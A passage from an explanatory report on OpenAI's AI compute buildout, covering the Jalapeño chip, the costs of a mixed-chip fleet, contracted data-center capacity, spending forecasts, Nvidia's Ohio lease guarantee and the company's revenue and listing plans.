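OpenAI would therefore need about 1.3 Jalapeños to replace one GB300 on this model, and 1.2 on DeepSeek R1. On GPT-OSS, one Jalapeño slightly outperforms one GB200. For a company that is short of electricity, work per kilowatt is a better measure than work per chip. But the extra chips cost money and take up space, and OpenAI has not published Jalapeño's price.

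Rated power also leaves out the servers, network and cooling. Jalapeño used no more than 550 watts in these tests, so its real advantage may be larger, but OpenAI doesn't say how much power the Nvidia chips used.

SemiAnalysis, which runs InferenceX, supports the main result. It found that on several leading open models, Jalapeño beat every Nvidia, AMD and Google chip the firm had been able to test. The firm also disputes that the chip works well only with OpenAI's own models. That is strong evidence for a first chip, though Nvidia will have newer products by the time OpenAI has many Jalapeños in service.

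OpenAI planned to start using its Jalapeño chip in its data centers by the end of 2026, in limited numbers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026), so the chip will do little to relieve a shortage of capacity for at least the next year. OpenAI will also keep buying chips from Nvidia and others for both training and inference.

### What a mix of chips asks of the team

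When Katti announced the Cerebras contract, he said OpenAI wanted a portfolio that "matches the right systems to the right workloads". Ruddarraju, who succeeded him, now has to run that portfolio, which includes chips from Nvidia, AMD, Amazon, Cerebras and OpenAI itself.

Software is the largest part of the work. A model consists of a series of mathematical operations, and each type of chip needs its own kernels, small programs that carry out those operations efficiently. If OpenAI served four families of models on five types of chip, its engineers would have to write, test and update kernels for 20 combinations, and a sixth type of chip would add four more.

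AI now does some of this work. OpenAI's engineers used its Codex coding tool to get three models that were not in Jalapeño's original plan running at high performance within two months. For some parts of GPT-OSS, AI-written kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those written by human experts. This makes a mixed fleet much more practical than it was a few years ago. Models still need testing on each type of chip, because chips round numbers slightly differently, and a model that works well on one may give worse answers on another until someone finds the cause.

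A mixed fleet also needs more spare capacity. Suppose that OpenAI has five types of chip, each serving an average of 100 units of demand that typically varies by 10 units either way. To be fairly safe, it keeps 20 spare units of each type, or 100 in all. If every chip could do every job, the ups and downs would partly cancel out. Total demand would vary by

10 × √5 ≈ 22 units

and about 45 spare units would give the same protection. The saving is smaller in practice, since people in one country tend to use all of OpenAI's products at the same hours. But the example explains why engineers put so much effort into making models run on several chips, even when one of them is clearly the best.

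A Cerebras machine that is idle at night cannot easily join a training run on Nvidia GPUs, because the slowest machine would limit the speed of the whole run and the software may not work across both. Ruddarraju's planners therefore have to decide years ahead how many of each type to order. Repair teams also need separate spare parts and instruction for each system, and data center designers have to allow for racks with different power and cooling needs.

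In return, OpenAI is less exposed to a shortage or a price rise at any one supplier. The Ohio lease reduces that protection because it commits OpenAI's largest site to Nvidia for the length of the agreement.

### Katti's "double-digit gigawatts"

Katti's claim of more than ten gigawatts is correct if it refers to contracted capacity. That capacity includes 8 gigawatts of IT power in Ohio and about 2.3 in Georgia, for a total of about 10.3. The Trainium and Cerebras contracts add up to 2.75 gigawatts more, although their figures may be based on a different measure of power.

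Nvidia has promised credit support for only the first 4.25 gigawatts in Ohio, with an option on the rest. If only that part of the Ohio project is counted, the four projects total about 9.3 gigawatts. The claim therefore depends on at least some of the later Ohio phases, which don't yet have power plants or financing.

Very little of this capacity is running. Measured as power for the whole site, OpenAI's large US campuses divide roughly as follows:

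| Stage | Power | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| Operating | 1.2 GW | Abilene |
| Under construction or in preparation | About 8 GW | The six other Stargate sites |
| Contracted, with major approvals missing | About 14.4 GW | Pike County (11.2 GW) and Georgia (3.2 GW) |

Abilene is about 5% of the total. The middle row is on the high side because it counts the full planned size of each site, including buildings not yet under construction. The table leaves out campuses abroad, such as the one in Abu Dhabi that OpenAI and its partners announced in May 2025.

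Counting the servers that OpenAI rents from cloud companies would raise the total capacity in operation. In January 2026 the company put its total computing capacity for the previous year at about 1.9 gigawatts, most of which must have been outside Abilene. Some of that overlaps with the 1.2 gigawatts now running there. A fair guess is that OpenAI will have 2 to 3 gigawatts in operation at the end of 2026, or more if the cloud companies added a lot of servers during the year. Even 3 gigawatts would be only about an eighth of the capacity in use or planned.

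Construction at Abilene began in 2024, so none of its capacity comes from the contracts made during Katti's year. Of the four projects from his tenure that have a known size, only Cerebras is known to have served customers by the time he left. That is normal for data centers, but it means Ruddarraju will get much of the credit or blame for whether those contracts produce any capacity.

### Europe and the paused British project

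Almost all of these sites are in the United States. Constantin wrote at the time of the handover that Europe was "barely in the portfolio".

OpenAI planned a project in Britain, Stargate UK, with Nvidia and the data center company Nscale. OpenAI was going to take up to 8,000 GPUs in the first quarter of 2026, and perhaps 31,000 later. Munene reports that OpenAI paused the project in April, saying it was waiting for the "right conditions" for a long-term investment. Munene gives high energy prices and regulation as the reasons, along with a British debate about copyright and AI training. OpenAI said it was still exploring the project but set no new date.

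The project was easy to pause because OpenAI's agreement with the British government was not binding, and nobody had confirmed any construction at Cobalt Park, one of the possible sites. It was also small. At 2.9 kilowatts each, 31,000 GPUs would need about 90 megawatts, less than 3% of the power planned for Georgia.

Distance alone is not much of a problem for European users, because a request can cross the Atlantic in a fraction of a second, while a long answer takes several seconds to generate. Local data centers matter more to governments, banks and hospitals that want their data to stay in the country. OpenAI can rent servers in Europe for these customers without building a campus there, but it will then depend on the cloud companies' prices and available capacity.

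## How the buildout is paid for

OpenAI expects to spend about $750 billion on compute by 2030, but its revenue in November 2026 was running at about $50 billion a year. Developers, cloud companies and their lenders therefore put up much of the money first, and OpenAI repays them over many years through rent and cloud bills. Constantin reported that Ruddarraju told Bloomberg he would now spend more time on commercial work, and the lease and cloud contracts are a large part of that work.

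### The published totals

In November 2025, Sam Altman wrote on X that OpenAI was looking at commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026, the company gave investors a much lower target of around $600 billion for compute by 2030, according to Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026).

The Wall Street Journal reported on 22 July that OpenAI had raised its spending forecast to about $750 billion. A Chinese summary by 钛媒体, *OpenAI上调云服务支出预测至7500亿美元，斥资300亿美元建数据中心*, attributes the increase to new deals with cloud companies. 鲍 and 张 write in *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元！公司仍直呼“算力非常不足* that the New York Times' DealBook newsletter repeated the figure on 9 September, citing an unnamed person.

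Nine days later, the Financial Times reported a still higher number from a presentation OpenAI had prepared in July for a computing deal. The presentation showed about $856 billion for compute and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030.

Mark Moerdler, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, added up the contracts OpenAI has disclosed and estimated that the company's spending on computing infrastructure could reach $614 billion by 2030, according to *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元* (杨, 2026).

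| Total | Who gave it, and when | What it counts | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.4 trillion | Altman, November 2025 | Commitments over eight years | $175 billion |
| $600 billion | OpenAI to investors, February 2026 | Compute by 2030 | $120 billion |
| $750 billion | The Wall Street Journal's sources, July 2026 | Compute by 2030, apparently mostly cloud contracts | $150 billion |
| $856 billion | OpenAI presentation, July 2026 | Compute and infrastructure, 2026 to 2030 | $171 billion |
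| $614 billion | Bernstein, November 2026 | Disclosed contracts, payments by 2030 | $123 billion |

The averages assume that the totals ending in 2030 all start in 2026. Real spending will be lower at first and higher later.

The current forecast for compute is $750 billion. The $856 billion figure is better for the whole buildout because it comes from a company document and includes infrastructure. Stan warns that the two figures may cover different categories, and the extra $106 billion could well be for sites that OpenAI builds or leases itself. Bernstein's total is lower because it leaves out anything OpenAI plans to buy but has not yet announced.

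The $1.4 trillion figure is out of date. Five years of spending at Altman's average rate would total $875 billion, so by July OpenAI was planning to spend almost as fast as it had planned to before the February cut.

Bernstein lists OpenAI contracts worth about $300 billion with Oracle, $250 billion with Microsoft, $138 billion with Amazon and up to $22.4 billion with CoreWeave. These four add up to about $710 billion, nearly $100 billion more than Bernstein expects OpenAI to pay by 2030 on all its disclosed contracts. The rest is due after 2030, and Bernstein expects annual payments to peak at $184 billion in 2031, a year after most of the published forecasts end.

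### How a guarantee lets a developer borrow

A developer borrows against the rent it expects, so its lenders examine the tenant as carefully as the building. According to Futurum's *NVIDIA’s Credit Support Buys Exclusivity at OpenAI’s Ohio Data Center*, lenders know how to value land, buildings and grid connections over 30 years, but the tenant is harder to assess.

OpenAI is that kind of tenant. Nvidia explains in *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*, its essay on the Ohio project, that AI labs may have strong demand and fast-growing revenue but lack the credit record to secure such sites alone. A bank that doubts whether OpenAI will still be paying rent in 2040 can refuse the loan, lend less or charge more interest.

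If a company with strong credit promises to cover losses from a default, lenders can rely on that company as well as on the tenant. They lend more, or at lower interest rates, and the developer can start building.

Suppose, with invented round numbers, that a data center costs $10 billion. The developer puts in $2 billion and borrows $8 billion, repaid at $400 million a year for 20 years. The tenant's rent brings in $1 billion a year after running costs. Lenders who distrust the tenant want 10% interest, which is $800 million in the first year. With the repayment, the developer would owe $1.2 billion, more than the rent, so the project fails. With a guarantee, the lenders accept 6%. The first-year bill falls to $880 million, which the rent covers.

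Suppose the tenant defaults after five years. The developer still owes $6 billion, and the guarantor has promised that the lease will be worth at least that much. The owner first looks for a new tenant, then for a buyer.

| What the owner finds | Money recovered | Guarantor pays | Lenders lose | Lenders' loss with no guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new tenant at the old rent | $6 billion or more | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
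| A new tenant at a lower rent | $4.5 billion | $1.5 billion | Nothing | $1.5 billion |
| Only a buyer, in a glut | $2 billion | $4 billion | Nothing | $4 billion |

In the last two cases the developer loses its own $2 billion, because the lenders take everything the site brings in. The guarantor can then try to recover its payment from the tenant. If the tenant were bankrupt and paid 10% of what it owed, the guarantor would get back $400 million of the $4 billion.

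### What Nvidia has promised in Ohio

Nvidia's guarantee for the Pike County campus, where OpenAI expects its first capacity in 2028, works much the same way. Some reports made it sound like a payment. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026) opens with the claim that Nvidia had "agreed to spend as much as $105 billion", and a photo caption in Hong's *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* (2026) calls it an investment. Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026) more accurately describes "financing partly guaranteed by Nvidia", but gives the lease as 10 years instead of 20.

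In its quarterly report of 26 August, Nvidia (2026) describes guarantees capped at $105 billion in total, covering leases on about 4.25 of the campus's 8 gigawatts. It has to pay only after certain defaults by the tenant. Separately, Nvidia is investing $1.5 billion in cash in SB Energy, the SoftBank company that will own the campus (Rooprai and Bautzer, *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee*).

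Accounts also disagree about what the guarantee covers. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*, writes that Nvidia backs the value of the data centers, not the rent. Nvidia's quarterly report refers to "defined portions of lease and power payments". Nvidia's essay mentions both, and its 17 August filing, quoted in Universal Asset Owners' *NVIDIA capped it at $105bn. The power is 92% gas* (2026), explains how they fit together: each lease has a guaranteed minimum value, and if OpenAI fails to pay or becomes insolvent, Nvidia makes up the difference between that value and whatever SB Energy recovers. According to Dina, SB Energy must first look for another tenant at the same price and then try to sell. Nvidia therefore doesn't take over OpenAI's monthly bills, but the lost payments probably help determine how much Nvidia owes.

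The protection has several limits:

- It starts only when the lease on a finished phase begins. The 4.25 gigawatts will come in nine phases, so if OpenAI ran into trouble in 2027, the lenders behind half-finished buildings would apparently have no claim on Nvidia.
- The amount for each phase shrinks over the 20-year lease.
- It ends early if OpenAI gets a satisfactory credit rating.
- It applies to land, power and buildings, not to chips.

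The last limit matters most for OpenAI's budget, because OpenAI or someone else still has to finance the chips. Nvidia expects to earn $150 billion to $200 billion from each generation of chips installed in those 4.25 gigawatts, and the site could go through several generations in 20 years. Land, buildings and utility works would cost about $51 billion, based on Epoch AI's estimate of $12 billion per gigawatt. A week before the Ohio deal, Nvidia and six financial firms announced separate funding platforms for AI infrastructure, with a target of more than $500 billion, and some of that money may pay for the chips.

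The guarantee is smaller than the $250 billion Nvidia first considered. Its shares fell 4.5% in a morning when news of those discussions came out in July, according to Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* (2026). If the $250 billion was for all 8 gigawatts, the same terms for 4.25 gigawatts would have come to about $133 billion, so Nvidia evidently cut the guarantee by more than the lower capacity explains.

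OpenAI has also agreed to repay anything Nvidia pays out. This would help Nvidia if OpenAI were solvent and walked away from a lease, but if OpenAI were insolvent, Nvidia would have to seek repayment alongside the other creditors. The State of AI noted that several outlets treated the agreement as reassuring.

Critics call the arrangement circular because Nvidia's promise helps SB Energy borrow to build the site, which OpenAI then fills with Nvidia's chips. Nvidia denies this, because OpenAI will pay the rent and other companies could use the site if OpenAI left. Nvidia is right that no money goes round in a circle unless OpenAI defaults. It can also afford the $105 billion promise, which is less than two quarters' profit at the rate it earned from May to July 2026.

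The risks are still closely connected. OpenAI would be most likely to default when demand for AI was weak, and replacement tenants would then be scarce and Nvidia's sales would probably be falling. Universal Asset Owners similarly argues that the value of the site depends on demand for the guarantor's product.

### What the other partners have at stake

SoftBank bears financial risk both as an investor in OpenAI and as the owner of SB Energy, OpenAI's landlord in Ohio. OpenAI and SoftBank put $1 billion into SB Energy earlier in 2026, so OpenAI owns a small part of the company it will pay rent to. In August, Reuters' sources told Rooprai and Bautzer that the financing was still undecided. They said SB Energy would first raise equity, perhaps from SoftBank directly or through a stock market listing, and then borrow through project loans and possibly bonds. SoftBank's share of the risk therefore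 depends partly on how much equity the lenders demand. Japan's investment agreement with the United States is also due to supply $33.3 billion for the gas plants, according to a Department of Energy fact sheet cited by Universal Asset Owners.

Oracle depends more on OpenAI than the other cloud companies do. According to 鲍 and 张, it had $638 billion of signed work still to deliver, and its $300 billion OpenAI contract would be nearly half of that if little of it has been delivered so far. Oracle has to build capacity before it can deliver it, and 鲍 and 张 report capital spending of $55.7 billion and a cash outflow of $23.7 billion after that spending. They give these as figures for one quarter, but they almost certainly cover a full year, since Oracle expects to spend about $70 billion in all of the next year. It plans to raise around $40 billion, half of it by selling shares.

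Oracle also takes on power bills. If OpenAI stopped using the servers in Michigan, Oracle and Related Digital would presumably still owe the local utility for electricity.

CoreWeave is much smaller and relies on debt, customers' prepayments and share sales. It spent $5.7 billion more than it took in during the second quarter of 2026. Its contract with OpenAI is for at most $22.4 billion of capacity, and OpenAI may buy less. Bernstein considers specialist firms like CoreWeave more vulnerable than the large cloud companies if the shortage of computing capacity eases, because the specialists pay more to borrow and must keep signing new rental contracts.

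Microsoft and Amazon have other large businesses and could use the servers for other customers. OpenAI's $138 billion contract with Amazon runs for eight years, but the timing of its $250 billion commitment to Microsoft is not public.

OpenAI has no landlord to cover the cost of its Georgia campus. The press has reported that cost as $20 billion and as $30 billion. Both figures came from the company, the higher one from Katti. Unless OpenAI finds partners, it will have to raise all of that money itself, in addition to the cost of chips.

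### Revenue and the planned listing

The Wall Street Journal, citing anonymous sources, reported that OpenAI ended November with annualized revenue of roughly $50 billion, about the same as two months earlier and 20% below its plan. Annualized revenue is a recent period's sales projected over a full year, and OpenAI wouldn't tell Forlini (2026) how it does the calculation for *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. Wheatley (2026) writes in *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* that AI stocks had already fallen in October after an earlier report that the figure was much lower than people believed.

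The pause in revenue growth followed a 50% rise between the second and third quarters, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). People inside the company attributed the pause to customers not increasing their spending and to the poor reception of the GPT-6.2 model.

The plan needs growth to resume soon. OpenAI's July presentation put revenue at about $36 billion for 2026 and $350 billion for 2030, which requires growth of about 77% every year. If revenue followed that path exactly, it would total roughly $760 billion over the five years:

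36 + 64 + 112 + 198 + 350 ≈ 760

That is about $100 billion less than the $856 billion for compute and infrastructure, before salaries and other costs. The presentation projects a total cash outflow of $278 billion for the period. OpenAI's customers therefore have to pay for most of the buildout, and investors for the rest. If revenue came in 20% below projections every year, as it did against the plan in November, the outflow would grow by $152 billion unless the company spent less.

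The $278 billion was an improvement on the $305 billion OpenAI had projected in May, even though planned compute spending had risen. Stan attributes this to partners financing much of the construction. The benefit is temporary, because OpenAI repays the partners through rent and service charges. The Ohio lease will still be running in the late 2040s, long after the forecast ends.

OpenAI now expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, more than it had planned, according to The Information. A person familiar with its finances told Forlini that it has $130 billion on its balance sheet. If the July projection holds for the other four years, OpenAI will need

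$278 billion − $45 billion − $130 billion = $103 billion

of new money by the end of 2030. Anthropic's listing in November, the largest ever, raised $81 billion.

OpenAI's own listing is thus important to how it will pay for compute. When it filed confidentially in June, it had not decided when to list (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). In August, Friar suggested it might list before 2027 if growth held up (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). The company now plans to list in 2027. Meanwhile, it is struggling to complete a $20 billion private funding round, even after lowering both the amount and the valuation it wanted.

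A successful listing might also help OpenAI earn the credit rating that would end Nvidia's guarantee. Ruddarraju's staff could then negotiate leases without giving a supplier exclusive rights in return for its support. If the listing is late or disappointing, developers will probably keep asking for guarantees.

### Whether OpenAI can afford it

Critics argue that OpenAI is committing to payments faster than it is finding customers to cover them. In *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*, Hess (2026) mentions worries that the investments are too large. Landymore points to a $13.5 billion operating loss in the latest quarter and argues that OpenAI can no longer use growth to justify such losses. Hong asks whether investment or revenue comes first, since a supplier's guarantee can make demand for chips look stronger than customers' spending alone would.

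Friar's August post is OpenAI's fullest explanation of how it will pay for the buildout, although it gives no totals for revenue or spending. She argues that better models, software and chips get more useful work out of each unit of compute. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol set a record on a coding test while producing 54% fewer tokens than a competing model. Friar expects that as AI work gets cheaper, customers will find so many new uses for it that their total spending will rise. She calls this the Jevons paradox, the observation that people may use more of a resource when they learn to use it more efficiently. The resulting growth, she writes, "funds continued investment" in infrastructure.

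This can happen if customers respond strongly enough. If OpenAI halves its price, they have to buy more than twice as much for its revenue to rise. The 50% jump between the second and third quarters fits Friar's argument, but the lack of growth in autumn doesn't, especially since the sources blamed customers' spending. Two months after a badly received model is too short a period to settle the question, and OpenAI says that its annualized revenue from businesses doubled in the third quarter and that its advertising is growing quickly.

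OpenAI also says that it has too little compute. DealBook's source described it as very short of capacity in September, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that supply meets only about 70% of demand. A shortage in 2026 is a good reason to rent more servers now, but it is weaker evidence about demand in 2031, when payments under the existing contracts are due to peak.

Most of the $750 billion comes due only as the capacity comes into service, so critics who compare the total with one year's revenue make the problem look more immediate than it is. Bernstein expects that late construction, cancelled projects and changes in hardware orders could reduce or postpone some of the payments. OpenAI has the most room to change its plans at sites where work has not started. At sites that are nearly finished, it will owe rent or cloud fees whether or not its customers need the capacity.
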